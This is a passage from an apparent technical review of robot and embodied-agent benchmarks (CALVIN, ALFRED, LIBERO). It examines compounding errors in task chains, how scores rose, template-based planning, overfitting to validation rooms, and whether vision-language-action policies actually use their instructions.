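| Success per task (p) | ATC | Chains with all five tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.66 | 1% |
| 80% | 2.69 | 33% |
| 90% | 3.69 | 59% |
| 95% | 4.30 | 77% |
| 98.5% | 4.78 | 93% |

An agent that succeeds nine times out of ten on each task fails to finish about four chains in ten. *CounterAlign* describes the decline along the chain as a natural result of accumulating errors, not a flaw in one particular method. Small differences near the top of the scale also matter more than they seem. Raising the ATC from 4.50 to 4.78 requires cutting the failure rate per task from about 3.5% to 1.5%.

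### Are the five tasks independent?

The calculation assumes that success on one task tells us nothing about the next, and that position in the chain makes no difference. Published results often contradict this. Feng, Sun and Li (2026), in *PAIR*, list ABC→D results for about a dozen policies. One of them, HARP-VLA, completed the first task in 99.8% of chains and all five in 75.9%. If it had kept up its initial rate, it would have finished 99% of the chains. Dividing each success rate by the one before it gives the success rate among chains that got that far:

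| Position in the chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP-VLA's success rate on reaching this task | 99.8% | 96.9% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 89.9% |

The policy failed 1 in 500 first tasks but 1 in 10 fifth tasks. One likely reason is that the desk isn't reset between tasks. If the agent leaves a block half under the cabinet during the second task, it may not be able to reach that block in the fourth. The arm also starts later tasks in positions that may have been rare in training. The mix of tasks could matter too, because some tasks need preparation and so tend to come later. For example, an agent can only unstack blocks that are already stacked. The success rates alone don't show how much each factor contributes.

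A selection effect also works in the other direction. Chains with difficult tasks near the beginning tend to end early, so those that reach the fifth task tend to be the easier ones.

The policy in *RoboSeed* had a success rate between 88% and 91% at every position, which seems to fit the assumption much better, but its success rate varied widely between tasks. It succeeded in 46% of its attempts to push a block left or right, compared with 94% for all the other tasks combined. For pushes to the right alone, the rate was 31%.

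An agent with an ATC of 4.78 could have a similar weakness. If all 34 tasks were equally common, an agent could average 98.5% by always succeeding at 32 of them and failing the other two a quarter of the time. The score would mislead someone who needed a robot for one of those two tasks.

### The first baseline

The 2022 baseline used multi-context imitation learning, a method for learning from play that is mostly unlabelled. It takes any short stretch of the recording, treats the state at the end as the goal, and trains a policy to reproduce the recorded actions when given an image of that state. If an operator happened to slide the door open, for example, the movements before that become a demonstration of how to open it. The same policy also trains on the labelled clips, with a sentence in place of the image, so what it learns from images can help it follow sentences.

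The results were poor under every protocol. Mees and colleagues tried four combinations of sensors, and the best ATC was 0.65 for D→D, 0.40 for ABCD→D and 0.32 for ABC→D. The policy did worse when trained on all four scenes than on D alone, even though the larger dataset included the same data from D plus 18 more hours. Mees and colleagues suggest that simply pooling data from different scenes can interfere with learning.

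Performance also depended heavily on where the arm started. In the version with a gripper camera, D→D success was 51.8% on single tasks but 34.4% on the first task of a chain, which the arm started from a neutral position. The two tests use different mixes of tasks, so the starting position may not explain the whole difference. Another common error was handling the wrong block. The language model encoded instructions containing "red" and "blue" similarly, and the policy sometimes carried out the right movement on a block of the wrong colour.

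### How scores rose to 4.8

| | D→D | ABC→D | ABCD→D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First baseline, best sensors (2022) | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| RoboFlamingo | – | 2.48 | 4.09 |
| *Chain of World* (2026) | – | 4.21 | 4.47 |
| Best scores in Jiang and colleagues' 2026 audit | 4.52 | 4.78 | 4.80 |

The scores in the last row belong to three different policies. MMaDA-VLA scored 4.78 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored 4.80. Jiang and colleagues left out policies further trained with reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves through trial and error.

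One major change was to start from a pretrained vision-language model, as RoboFlamingo does. Such a model should already be able to tell red from blue, which the first baseline often couldn't. But RoboFlamingo did much worse in a new scene than in a familiar one, with an ATC 1.6 lower in ABC→D than in ABCD→D.

Another approach, used by GR-1 and its successor GR-2, was to pretrain on video. The network first learns to predict how a video will continue, which requires some knowledge of how hands and objects move, and then trains on robot data. According to *GR-2*, the newer model raised the share of complete chains in ABCD→D from 73.1% to 85.9%. More recent world-action models also learn to predict future observations, together with actions. One of them, *GreenWAM* (2026), reached 4.64 in ABC→D with a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of a few hundredths between two policies is little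 evidence that one is better.

Many policies now also use action chunks, outputting several steps at once and carrying them out before choosing again. The policy makes fewer separate decisions, so small errors have fewer chances to compound, and its movements are less hesitant. In the table from Feng and colleagues, OpenVLA, which predicts one step at a time, has an ATC of 3.27, while OpenVLA-OFT, a version that predicts chunks, has 4.28. Chunking doesn't explain the whole difference, because OpenVLA-OFT also changed how the model represents and learns actions. Chunking also prevents the arm from reacting to anything new until the chunk ends. The policy in *RoboSeed* carries out eight steps at a time, about a quarter of a second, and *RoboSeed* lists losing contact with the block during a chunk as one possible reason for its trouble with pushing.

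It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because the policies differ in size, pretraining data and sensors, and few papers change only one of these at a time. Almost all recent policies can do the first task, and their scores now differ mainly on the fourth and fifth. When Feng and colleagues added their method to a policy called VLA-Adapter, its success on the first task rose by only 0.1 percentage points, from 99.1%, but the share of complete chains rose by 3.7 points.

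The best policies now also handle scene D, which was supposed to be the difficult part of the benchmark, about as well as if they had trained there, at least with the blocks in the official test's fixed starting positions. The best scores for ABC→D and ABCD→D are only 0.02 apart, although they come from different policies. For a single method, the one in *Chain of World*, the gap is 0.26, a sixth of RoboFlamingo's.

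## What made ALFRED scores rise?

ALFRED scores rose mainly after developers stopped using networks that turn images and words directly into motion, the design still used by the policies that raised CALVIN scores. The best success rate in unseen test rooms went from 0.4% in 2020 to about 60% by 2024, and most of the systems behind that increase use separate components for language, mapping, search and movement.

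The first ALFRED agents were end-to-end, meaning one network took in the camera image and the instructions and output the next action. Bigger networks of this kind soon did better in familiar rooms. Given step-by-step instructions, a 2021 network called E.T. completed 38.4% of test tasks in rooms it had seen in training but only 8.6% in unseen rooms. ABP, from the same year, completed 44.6% and 15.4%.

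Inoue and Ohashi (2022), in *Prompter*, suspect that E.T. had memorised where the large objects stood, which would let it walk straight to them. In seen rooms, E.T.'s path-weighted success rate was 27.8%, compared with 25.1% for their own system, even though their system completed far more of the tasks.

The alternative is to build a map during the episode. HLSM did this in 2021 and scored 16.3% in unseen rooms using only the goal sentence. *FILM* (Min, Chaplot and colleagues, 2021) added a way to search for objects not yet on the map, and several later systems reuse large parts of its design.

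### One episode with FILM

Suppose the goal is "Put a hot potato slice on the counter". FILM begins with BERT, a small language model that Min and colleagues trained to sort goals into ALFRED's seven task types. It classifies this one as Heat & Place. Other copies of BERT then predict four details: the object (potato), the final receptacle (counter top), the movable container (none) and whether the object needs slicing (yes).

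FILM's language component takes a worker's sentence and predicts almost the same parameters that the ALFRED program used to generate the task. The training data contain the correct parameters for every sentence.

Next, FILM looks up a template for the task type. Min and colleagues wrote the seven templates by hand in under 20 minutes, after looking at seven training episodes. With the blanks filled in, the plan for the potato is roughly this:

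1. Pick up a knife.
2. Slice the potato.
3. Put the knife in the sink.
4. Pick up a potato slice.
5. Put it in the microwave and run the microwave.
6. Take the slice out.
7. Put it on a counter top.

The plan stays fixed for the rest of the episode. From here on, FILM uses the language only through this list.

At every step, FILM uses one network to estimate how far away each pixel of the camera image is and another to recognise and outline objects. It combines their outputs into 3D points and flattens these into a semantic map, a top-down grid of 240 by 240 squares, each 5 cm wide. The map records which types of object are in each square, where the obstacles are and which areas the agent has explored.

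If there is no knife on the map yet, a search network predicts where one might be from the furniture the agent has already seen. It divides the room into an 8 by 8 grid and gives each cell a probability. The agent picks a cell at random, weighted by these probabilities, and heads for it. It picks again every 25 steps until it finds a knife. Min and colleagues trained this network on the true positions of objects in the training rooms.

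FILM uses a standard path-finding algorithm to steer the agent around obstacles and fixed rules to control it near the target, so movement involves no learning. The agent turns until the knife is in view, checks that it is within 1.5 metres, and tries to pick it up. If the attempt fails, the agent may step back or to the side and try again. When the action succeeds, FILM moves on to the next item on the list.

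Given only the goal, FILM completed 25.8% of tasks in seen test rooms and 24.5% in unseen ones. This gap is much smaller than it was for E.T. and ABP, probably because FILM starts every episode with an empty map and so gains little from having been in a room before.

### What later systems changed

Prompter uses FILM's language and vision components without modification. Its most valuable change was to keep the simulated robot's centre at least 20 cm from the furniture, where FILM had allowed 10 cm. The robot's radius is about 20 cm. When Inoue and Ohashi put the 10 cm margin into Prompter, its success rate in the unseen validation rooms fell from 50.2% to 28.9%. An agent that keeps hitting furniture soon reaches ALFRED's limit of ten failed actions, so it fails many tasks whose instructions it interpreted correctly.

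Inoue and Ohashi also corrected the estimate of the agent's reach to allow for the camera's position, and had the agent stand half a metre back before opening a door. Each was worth about two percentage points. Finally, they replaced FILM's search network with a general language model, which estimates how likely a fork is to be near a sink, for example. This reached 50.2%, against 50.7% with FILM's trained network, but picking search locations at random still reached 48.2%. Inoue and Ohashi point out that ALFRED's rooms are too small to penalise a poor search properly, since most of the objects in a room fit within an area of 5 by 5 metres. (ReALFRED, a later version of the test, uses larger spaces scanned from real homes.)

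CAPEAM (2023) added memory and a planner that uses more context. *RePlan-Bot* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAPEAM still matches objects to ready-made action templates, so its plan may have the agent pick up a sponge without first opening the cabinet it is in. RePlan-Bot builds on CAPEAM and uses a large language model to check the plan at the start and again whenever a subtask takes too long. If the sponge is missing, the agent searches the cabinets one by one. Another network checks each movement against the camera image and replaces those likely to fail.

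*ESCAPE* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2026) instead changed how the map is built. FILM places an object on its map by estimating its distance, so a wrong estimate puts the object in the wrong place. ESCAPE starts from points in the room, calculates where each would appear in the camera image, and collects the visual information there. This removes the need to estimate distances. ESCAPE also lets the agent interrupt its route. If the agent is heading for a potato across the kitchen and another comes within reach, it takes the nearer one.

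*EPO* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) took a different approach and did at least as well. It trained one language model to turn instructions into subtasks and another to turn subtasks into actions. It also trained a reward model, which scores proposed subtasks and actions against what the agent has observed, so that the system could learn from tasks with no recorded solution. EPO ranked first on ALFRED's leaderboard at publication.

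### The official scores

All the scores below are success rates, in per cent, on ALFRED's test splits. An asterisk marks a score from another team's comparison.

| System | Date | Goal only: seen | Goal only: unseen | With steps: seen | With steps: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 2020 | – | – | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| E.T. | 2021 | – | – | 38.42* | 8.57* |
| ABP | 2021 | – | – | 44.55* | 15.43* |
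| HLSM | 2021 | 25.11* | 16.29* | – | – |
| FILM | 2021 | 25.77 | 24.46 | 27.67 | 26.49 |
| Prompter | 2022 | 47.95 | 41.53 | 51.17 | 45.32 |
| CAPEAM | 2023 | 47.36* | 43.69* | 51.79* | 46.11* |
| DISCO | 2024 | 58.00* | 54.70* | 59.50* | 56.50* |
| EPO | August 2024 | – | – | 64.79* | 62.35* |
| ThinkBot | 2025 | – | – | 62.69* | 57.82* |
| ESCAPE | April 2026 | 61.24 | 56.04 | 65.09 | 60.79 |
| RePlan-Bot | May 2026 | 49.23 | 44.79 | 52.05 | 47.61 |

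Humans succeeded 91% of the time in unseen rooms, so a large gap remains. General-purpose AI models score higher on tests derived from ALFRED, but those tests use different interfaces.

The table does not support every claim to be state of the art. Qian and colleagues make this claim for ESCAPE but do not compare it with EPO, whose listed score in unseen rooms is 1.6 points higher. Gong and colleagues make the same claim for RePlan-Bot but do not compare it with DISCO or ESCAPE, which both score about ten points higher on goals alone.

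Later papers also report different scores for the same system. Gong and colleagues reran CAPEAM and got 40.42% in unseen rooms from the goal alone, whereas Qian and colleagues list 43.69%. RePlan-Bot's improvement over CAPEAM, its starting point, is therefore either 4.4 points or 1.1. Min and colleagues list the first network at 3.9% in unseen rooms, ten times its real score, presumably because of a misplaced decimal point. The leaderboard has two entries for Prompter. Inoue and Ohashi report the lower one because the other relied on knowledge they considered too specific to ALFRED.

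### Better maps, the same parser

ESCAPE uses the language component from FILM, including its seven templates. Given only the goal, FILM completed 24.5% of tasks in unseen rooms and ESCAPE completed 56.0%. Both turn a sentence into a plan the same way, so the 31.6-point gain must come from mapping the room, finding objects and reaching them.

The teams' own counts of errors point the same way. Min and colleagues attribute 24.5% of FILM's failures in the unseen validation rooms to language errors, which is about 19.6% of all episodes. For ESCAPE, Qian and colleagues put language errors at 19.2% of all episodes. In almost five years, the share of tasks that these systems misread hardly changed. (The same calculation gives about 16% for Prompter, which has the same parser, so the teams may not count errors in quite the same way.)

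Language errors account for half of ESCAPE's failures, up from a quarter of FILM's, because ESCAPE avoids most of the other failures. Even if ESCAPE made no other errors, such as losing an object or hitting a table, it could complete only about 81% of the validation tasks with its current parser.

Experiments show that vision errors greatly limited FILM's performance. Its success rate in the unseen validation rooms was 20.1%. This rose to 55.1% when the simulator supplied true distances and object outlines, and by only another 7.4 points when FILM was also given correct interpretations of the language.

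Plan length seems to matter less. FILM succeeded in 23% of Heat & Place tasks in these rooms but in 16% of Pick & Place tasks, which usually have about three fewer subtasks. Min and colleagues suggest that success depends largely on picking up the first object, which in turn depends on the object's size and type and the kind of room. Heat & Place always involves food in a kitchen, whereas a Pick & Place object may be as small as a pencil.

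ESCAPE's most important component is the memory that carries the map from one step to the next. Without it, the success rate in unseen validation rooms drops from 61.3% to 27.2%. Being able to interrupt a route adds about four points. It also saves steps, which helps explain why ESCAPE's path-weighted success rate in unseen test rooms, 41.8% when given only the goal, is more than twice Prompter's 18.8%.

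Some of the gain comes from fitting the system closely to the simulator. ESCAPE's map has 100 by 100 squares, each 25 cm wide, which is the length of one step in ALFRED. With 80 or 120 squares per side, the success rate falls by about nine points. Qian and colleagues say 100 works better because the squares match the step length. Prompter's 20 cm margin is also specific to this robot. Using such facts is legitimate, and a developer could measure a physical robot too. But a robot in a real room isn't limited to 25 cm steps, so this part of the improvement may not carry over.

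### Do seven templates make planning trivial?

FILM, Prompter and ESCAPE plan an ALFRED task by choosing one of seven lists of steps and filling in the blanks. The lists took less than 20 minutes to write, and Min and colleagues say the lists cover every one of the more than 20,000 training episodes. On this view, a high ALFRED score is no evidence that an agent can plan, because the developers did the planning in advance.

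The small effect of step-by-step instructions fits this argument. They add between two and five points for FILM, Prompter, RePlan-Bot and ESCAPE, all of which already start from a plan template. Since the instructions spell out most of the plan, they would probably help a great deal if planning were the difficulty.

Min and colleagues tested a version of FILM that replaced the templates with a language model trained to write the list of subtasks. Success in the unseen validation rooms fell only slightly, from 20.1% to 18.0%, so the templates are convenient but not essential. However, this result does not show that the model can plan. Its training data contained thousands of subtask lists built on the same seven patterns, and a network can learn those patterns without being able to plan an eighth kind of chore.

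A harder test is to take the training data away. Four systems use large language models to plan with few or no ALFRED examples:

| Planner | Date | ALFRED examples for the planner | Input | Seen | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEx | 2024 | 70 episodes | Goal only | 43.51 | 41.27 |
| Socratic Planner | 2025 | None | Goal only | 18.66* | 13.47* |
| FlowPlan | 2025 | None | With steps | 40.31 | 35.64 |
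| AtomTree | October 2026 | None | Goal only | 39.92 | 41.20 |

In *OPEx*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write the plan after giving it the most relevant of 70 example episodes, ten for each of the seven task types. They also trained FILM on the same 70 episodes. In the unseen validation rooms, OPEx completed 38% of the tasks and FILM completed none. So FILM's seven templates are not enough by themselves, and it also needs thousands of labelled sentences to learn which template to choose and how to fill in the blanks. But OPEx still gets the seven task types indirectly, from its examples.

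*FlowPlan* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses no labelled data, but it first has a language model classify each instruction as one of ALFRED's seven task types. It then adds a description of that type, with its rules, to the later prompts, as a looser kind of template.

AtomTree (Zhai, Sha and Li, 2026) plans without templates or task types. It gives a language model, DeepSeek-V3, the current goal, what the agent is holding, the objects in view and a record of earlier actions. The model either carries out one action or splits the goal into smaller ones. When an action fails, AtomTree goes back to the larger goal and plans that part again. It scores 41.2% in unseen rooms, almost level with Prompter's 41.5%.

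Zhai and colleagues also measured what each part of this arrangement contributes in the unseen validation rooms. When the same language model chose one action at a time, it completed 14.0% of tasks. Splitting goals into subgoals raised this to 24.7%, adding the record of earlier actions raised it to 40.2%, and adding replanning raised it to 42.4%. Without the record, the agent might wash a lettuce, receive the subgoal "put the washed lettuce into the refrigerator", and start washing it again.

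Planning in ALFRED does not seem trivial, since the way a system organises it makes a threefold difference. Zhai and colleagues also examined FLARE, an earlier planner that works from a few examples. Planning errors caused 68.7% of FLARE's failures when the correct plan had more than seven steps, compared with 38.9% for shorter plans.

The argument about templates therefore holds for some systems but not for the tasks themselves. Someone who knows the seven task types can work out the plans before the test begins, but planning is still difficult for a system that has to derive the plan from the goal. Prompter and AtomTree both score about 41%, but only AtomTree's score is evidence of planning. Even that evidence is limited, because AtomTree treats heating, cleaning and cooling as single commands, so its language model never has to plan steps such as closing the microwave door.

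Templates fail when a task needs a step they don't include. If the potato is in a closed fridge, FILM's plan contains no instruction to open it, and the agent can't add one. Objects in closed containers accounted for 13% of Prompter's failures, or roughly 6% of its validation episodes. The language model in RePlan-Bot can add the missing step and can also correct a badly named object, such as changing "cup" to "mug" when there is only a mug. When Gong and colleagues removed the language model, success in unseen test rooms fell from 47.6% to 44.7%. Being able to depart from a template therefore seems to add a few percentage points in ALFRED, far less than a good map does.

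### Four validation rooms

The four unseen validation rooms are a kitchen, a living room, a bedroom and a bathroom. Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* that results in these rooms can poorly predict results in the eight unseen test rooms.

Researchers changed an end-to-end network so that it looked in several directions before each move, and trained it to tell when to walk and when to handle objects. Every change helped in the unseen validation rooms, where the final version beat ABP, but it did much worse than ABP on the test.

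| | Unseen validation rooms | Unseen test rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' network | 13.8% | 8.57% |
| ABP | 12.55% | 15.43% |

The validation lead of 1.25 points was only about ten episodes out of 821. It could easily be luck, since Kim and colleagues saw success rates vary by about three points when they retrained the same network from a different random start. The deficit of nearly seven points on the test is harder to explain by luck. They suggest that their design choices were too closely adapted to the look of the validation rooms, even though the network never trained in them.

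Among other systems, FILM scored higher on the test (24.5%) than in validation (20.1%) when given only the goal, while Prompter scored lower on the test (41.5%) than in validation (50.2%) under the same condition. Prompter's lead over FILM was 30 points in the validation rooms, which Prompter's developers used to compare versions of their system, and 17 points in the test rooms, which they did not use for that purpose.

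The validation set has only four rooms, so a single piece of furniture can influence a design decision. In its kitchen, the sink looks so flat from a distance that FILM's vision component rarely detects it. FILM's search network sends the agent towards the counters, where it gets a better view, and this raised success on Clean & Place tasks from 14.2% to 33.6%. For all other tasks combined, success fell from 20.2% to 17.9%, leaving a net gain of 0.24 points, or two episodes. If the sink had been easier to see, Min and colleagues might reasonably have dropped the search network, which also added 1.9 points on the test set.

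A developer who compares many versions of an agent will tend to pick one that happens to suit these four rooms. If the episodes were spread evenly across the rooms, a version that did 20 points better in just one of them would gain five points overall, more than enough to win most comparisons. That gain might not carry over to the eight test rooms at all.

ALFRED's limit of one test submission a week makes this harder to detect, because it forces teams to rely on validation. Kim and colleagues suspect that most teams with a disappointing test result keep changing the agent until its test score improves, and only then publish. The published agent may then be adapted to the test rooms instead. They recommend ranking methods by the average score of several trained versions rather than by a single run. Min and colleagues did something similar when they retrained FILM's search network from four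 more random starts. When the agent was given only the goal, scores in unseen test rooms ranged from 23.5% to 25.5%.

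## Do high scores show that an agent understands its instructions?

A high score is evidence that an agent uses its instructions only if the agent could not have reached that score without them. On many LIBERO tasks, an agent can score well without instructions. This is harder on ALFRED and CALVIN because the same room or desk allows many different tasks, but even there an agent may use an instruction without understanding much of it.

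### When the scene gives the task away

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, state the problem in terms of information. Call the instruction L, the agent's action A and the view of the scene V. For a single scene v, the uncertainty about which instruction comes with it is

H(L|v) = −Σ p(ℓ|v) log₂ p(ℓ|v)

where the sum runs over all possible instructions ℓ. The average over scenes, H(L|V), is the uncertainty that remains once the agent has seen the scene. The quantity I(L;A|V) is the information that the instruction gives about the action beyond what the scene already gives. It has an upper limit:

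I(L;A|V) = H(L|V) − H(L|A,V) ≤ H(L|V)

The limit holds because H(L|A,V), the uncertainty left after someone has also watched the action, cannot be negative.

Suppose that one arrangement of groceries always comes with the instruction to put the alphabet soup in the basket. That instruction has a probability of 1, so the uncertainty is 0 bits, and reading it cannot help the agent choose what to do. If another scene comes with ten equally likely tasks, the uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and an agent that can't read will pick the right task by guessing one time in ten. Hou and Zhao (2026) state in *LangGap* that when k tasks share a scene, such an agent can succeed in at most 1/k of the episodes.

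LIBERO contains both kinds of scene. In three of its suites each scene goes with one task, while in LIBERO-Goal the same objects in the same layout serve for ten. Lian and colleagues trained a policy on all four suites with the instructions removed and compared it with the same policy trained normally:

| Suite | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
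| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |

The Goal result is almost exactly what guessing among ten tasks would give. A policy that had never received an instruction averaged 71.4% across the four suites. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, the gap was also small, with scores of 44.6% without instructions and 47.8% with them.

A policy without instructions seems to need familiar scenes to succeed. Lian and colleagues also trained policies on recordings of physical robots and tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the recordings. The policy without instructions almost never succeeded there, while one of the same design with instructions had a 55.2% success rate.

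When the scene determines the instruction, the training data give a policy no reward for reading it. Lian and colleagues go further and argue that the policy cannot learn to depend on language at all, which is too strong, because a policy built on a pretrained vision-language model may still respond to words it learned elsewhere. The limit can also be misleadingly high. If twenty people word the same chore in twenty different ways, the uncertainty about the instruction is 4.3 bits, but none of it affects what the agent should do.

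### ALFRED without the words

ALFRED has 2,685 combinations of task parameters spread over 120 rooms, or about 22 per room. If a room's combinations were equally likely and nothing else revealed the task, an agent that couldn't read its instructions would finish fewer than 5% of its tasks, even if it did everything else perfectly.

Shridhar and colleagues trained a version of their first network without any language. It completed 0.2% of test tasks in both seen and unseen rooms, or three episodes in each. The same network with language completed 2.1% in seen rooms and 0.5% in unseen rooms. They conclude that the tasks require language, and the result in seen rooms supports this. In unseen rooms, the comparison is between three episodes and about eight, too few to show much. The partial-credit scores there were also nearly equal, at 6.6% of goal conditions without language and 7.1% with it.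 The early networks navigated new rooms so poorly that knowing the task hardly helped them.

The picture changes in the separate sub-goal tests, where the network takes over from the expert. These are its path-weighted success rates, in per cent, on the validation splits:

| Sub-goal | Seen, no language | Seen, with language | Unseen, no language | Unseen, with language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to a place | 28 | 49 | 17 | 21 |
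| Pick up an object | 22 | 32 | 9 | 20 |
| Put an object down | 71 | 80 | 31 | 51 |
| Heat an object | 87 | 85 | 86 | 88 |
| Switch something on or off | 90 | 97 | 4 | 54 |
| Average of all eight types | 59 | 67 | 30 | 45 |

In seen rooms, the network without language kept almost nine tenths of its average score. This is compatible with its near-total failure on whole tasks, because here the expert has already revealed most of the plan. An agent standing in front of a microwave with a potato in its hand can guess that it should heat the potato. It is harder to guess where to walk next, and in seen rooms removing the language hurt navigation the most.

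The average also understates the role of language because it gives walking one eighth of the weight, although an agent has to walk somewhere before most of the other sub-goals. A benchmark that reported only these averages would make language look like a minor help, even though the agent could barely finish a task without it.

The later systems complete around 60% of tasks in unseen rooms, and with about 22 tasks per room, they must be getting the task from the instructions. They need fairly little from the wording, though, since a system like FILM only has to choose one of seven templates and fill in a few names.

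### Following the right step at the right time

An agent that has step-by-step instructions might be expected to concentrate on the step it is carrying out. ALFRED records which stretch of each demonstration belongs to which instruction, and Chiang, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Are you doing what I say?*, used this to check. At every step they found the word that received the most attention from the network, meaning the greatest weight in its calculation, and noted which instruction contained that word. Their boundary adherence score (BAS) is

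BAS = (steps where the network focuses on the current instruction) / (all steps)

If the agent is walking to the sink but the network gives the most weight to a word in the next instruction, "wash the mug", the step counts as a miss. Chiang and colleagues also calculated a gradient-based version, which uses the word whose encoding most affects the training error for the next action. Random focus would score about 0.3.

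They compared the first ALFRED network with MOCA, a 2020 system that uses one branch to find objects and another to choose actions. They also added a step counter to MOCA to narrow its attention to one instruction at a time. One version learned to keep count, and another received the correct count. All figures are for the validation rooms, and the BAS values are the attention-based versions.

| | BAS, seen | BAS, unseen | Task success, seen | Task success, unseen |
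|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0.59 | 0.35 | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| MOCA | 0.45 | 0.44 | 19.2% | 3.8% |
| MOCA with a trained counter | 0.78 | 0.72 | 19.5% | 3.9% |
| MOCA with the correct count | 0.99 | 0.99 | 6.2% | 0.5% |

In seen rooms, MOCA focused on the right instruction less often than the first network did, yet it completed five times as many tasks. In unseen rooms, MOCA scored higher than the first network when focus was measured by attention, but slightly lower when it was measured by gradients (0.35 versus 0.36). MOCA's better way of finding objects probably mattered more than which instruction it focused on.

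MOCA performed much worse when it focused almost perfectly on the current instruction. Chiang and colleagues suggest that one instruction can contain information useful for carrying out another. For example, an agent that reads only "walk to the sink" may stop at an awkward spot, whereas one that has also read "wash the mug" has a reason to stop within reach of the tap.

Chiang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the trained counter's results that better alignment improves performance. Its gain over MOCA's published score is two or three episodes in seen rooms and one in unseen rooms, which is too small to be real evidence of an improvement. The BAS seems to be a poor guide to whether an agent has understood what to do.

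### Rewording the instructions in LIBERO

Policies now succeed so often on LIBERO that researchers can change the instructions and see how often they still succeed. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven types of change. The table shows by how many percentage points each change lowered the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, of the policy π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, and of the ten policies on average.

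| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 37 | 78 | 62 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 88 | 60 |
| Image noise | 20 | 15 | 40 |
| Object layout | 20 | 24 | 30 |
| Lighting | 11 | 15 | 30 |
| Wording | 16 | 33 | 25 |
| Background | 5 | 16 | 23 |

A language model reworded the instructions. Some new versions added irrelevant chatter, and others replaced names with descriptions, such as "the flat surface used for holding food" for a plate. On average, rewording hurt performance less than any other change except a new background, so Fei and colleagues describe the policies as largely insensitive to language.

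That description fits OpenVLA-OFT and its close relatives, which lost between 14 and 22 points, but not the original OpenVLA, which fell from 76.5% to 26.8%, or π0. A small loss is also ambiguous, because rewording instructions doesn't affect a policy that ignores them.

To test whether OpenVLA-OFT was ignoring its instructions, Fei and colleagues gave it an empty one. Its success rate on the Object suite barely changed. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually reached for the original object, in one episode picking up the soup when the instruction asked for butter.

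*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour. When the instruction to put the salad dressing in the basket was replaced with "xxx", a policy still reached for the salad dressing. When the bottle was missing, it closed its gripper on empty air. The paper points out that LIBERO tests policies on the same tasks they were trained on, with the same instructions, objects and goals and only slightly different starting positions. When the positions changed more, or the task changed, the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to around zero. The newer π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on the Goal suite when objects were moved.

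The salad dressing examples come from scenes in which the task is always the same, so they show that the policy didn't need the instruction there. They don't show that it couldn't have used one. *LIBERO-PRO* is also inconsistent about how rewording affects policies. Zhou and colleagues write that the policies are severely sensitive to small paraphrases, but also that they look stable when the instructions change because of overfitting. Each claim could be true of different policies and suites, but both can't be true of all of them.

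### "Do something"

The Goal suite is a better test because a policy needs the instruction there. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced every LIBERO instruction with a generic phrase such as "do something". *When Does Language Matter?* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2026) translated the instructions into nine other languages, including Chinese, French and Arabic. All the policies had been trained in the usual way and had success rates between 85% and 99% on each suite with the original English instructions.

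| Success, % | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, "do something" | 29.2 | 43.4 | 2.2 | 30.2 |
| π0.5, "do something" | 47.8 | 56.2 | 10.8 | 72.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, nine languages | 49–64 | 73–98 | 6–15 | 65–84 |
| π0.5, nine languages | 68–75 | 68–81 | 11–17 | 71–78 |

Scores on the Goal suite fall sharply in every row, mostly to around the one in ten expected from guessing. These policies were therefore using their English instructions on that suite, and a policy that ignored language could not have reached the original 95%.

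π0's 43.4% on Object is harder to interpret. The policy that Lian and colleagues trained without instructions scored 99.6% on the same suite, so the scene contains everything a policy needs. If π0 simply ignored language, "do something" should have made no difference. It lost more than half its success, which suggests that its movements depend on the instruction even where the instruction is redundant, and that unfamiliar text throws it off.

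Zhan and colleagues also modified π0 to contrast its predictions with and without the instruction. Given "do something", the modified version scored 96.2% on Object, where it could rely on the scene alone, but only 5.4% on Goal, where it needed the instruction.

A policy can depend on the text of an instruction without understanding it. When Zhan and colleagues randomly shuffled the words of each instruction, π0's average success rate fell only from 94% to 89%, and π0.5's did not change. LIBERO's instructions differ enough in vocabulary that a policy can tell them apart without grammar.

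On the Goal suite, mild synonyms lowered π0's success rate by about four points, but replacing object names with descriptions, such as a sealed container for pouring grape-based drinks instead of "wine bottle", lowered it to 7.4%. π0.5 fell to 30.4%. These results suggest that familiar words matter a great deal, at least to π0, and that the policies have little ability to work out unfamiliar descriptions. Nobody would speak to a robot this way, so a low score here is less worrying than a low score on the translations, which are ordinary sentences, though the translations may not matter to a user who speaks only English.

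Dong and colleagues found that the effect of language is also uneven within an episode. They compared a policy's internal state under English and translated instructions at each step, and found that the differences were concentrated at certain steps, which were largely the same in every language. To locate these steps, they calculated how strongly the action depended on the words relative to the image. The information argument could explain this pattern. Ten tasks may be possible before the arm moves, but once the gripper is holding the wine bottle, most are ruled out and the policy can continue for a while using only the camera image.

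### New requests in old scenes

Hou and Zhao added 59 tasks to the 40 standard LIBERO ones, using the same scenes, and checked in the simulator that each new task was physically possible. π0.5 attempted every task 20 times.

| | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO tasks | 40 | 93.8% |
| Different object to move | 38 | 29.3% |
| Different place to put it | 13 | 0% |
| Object identified by a different spatial description | 5 | 11.0% |
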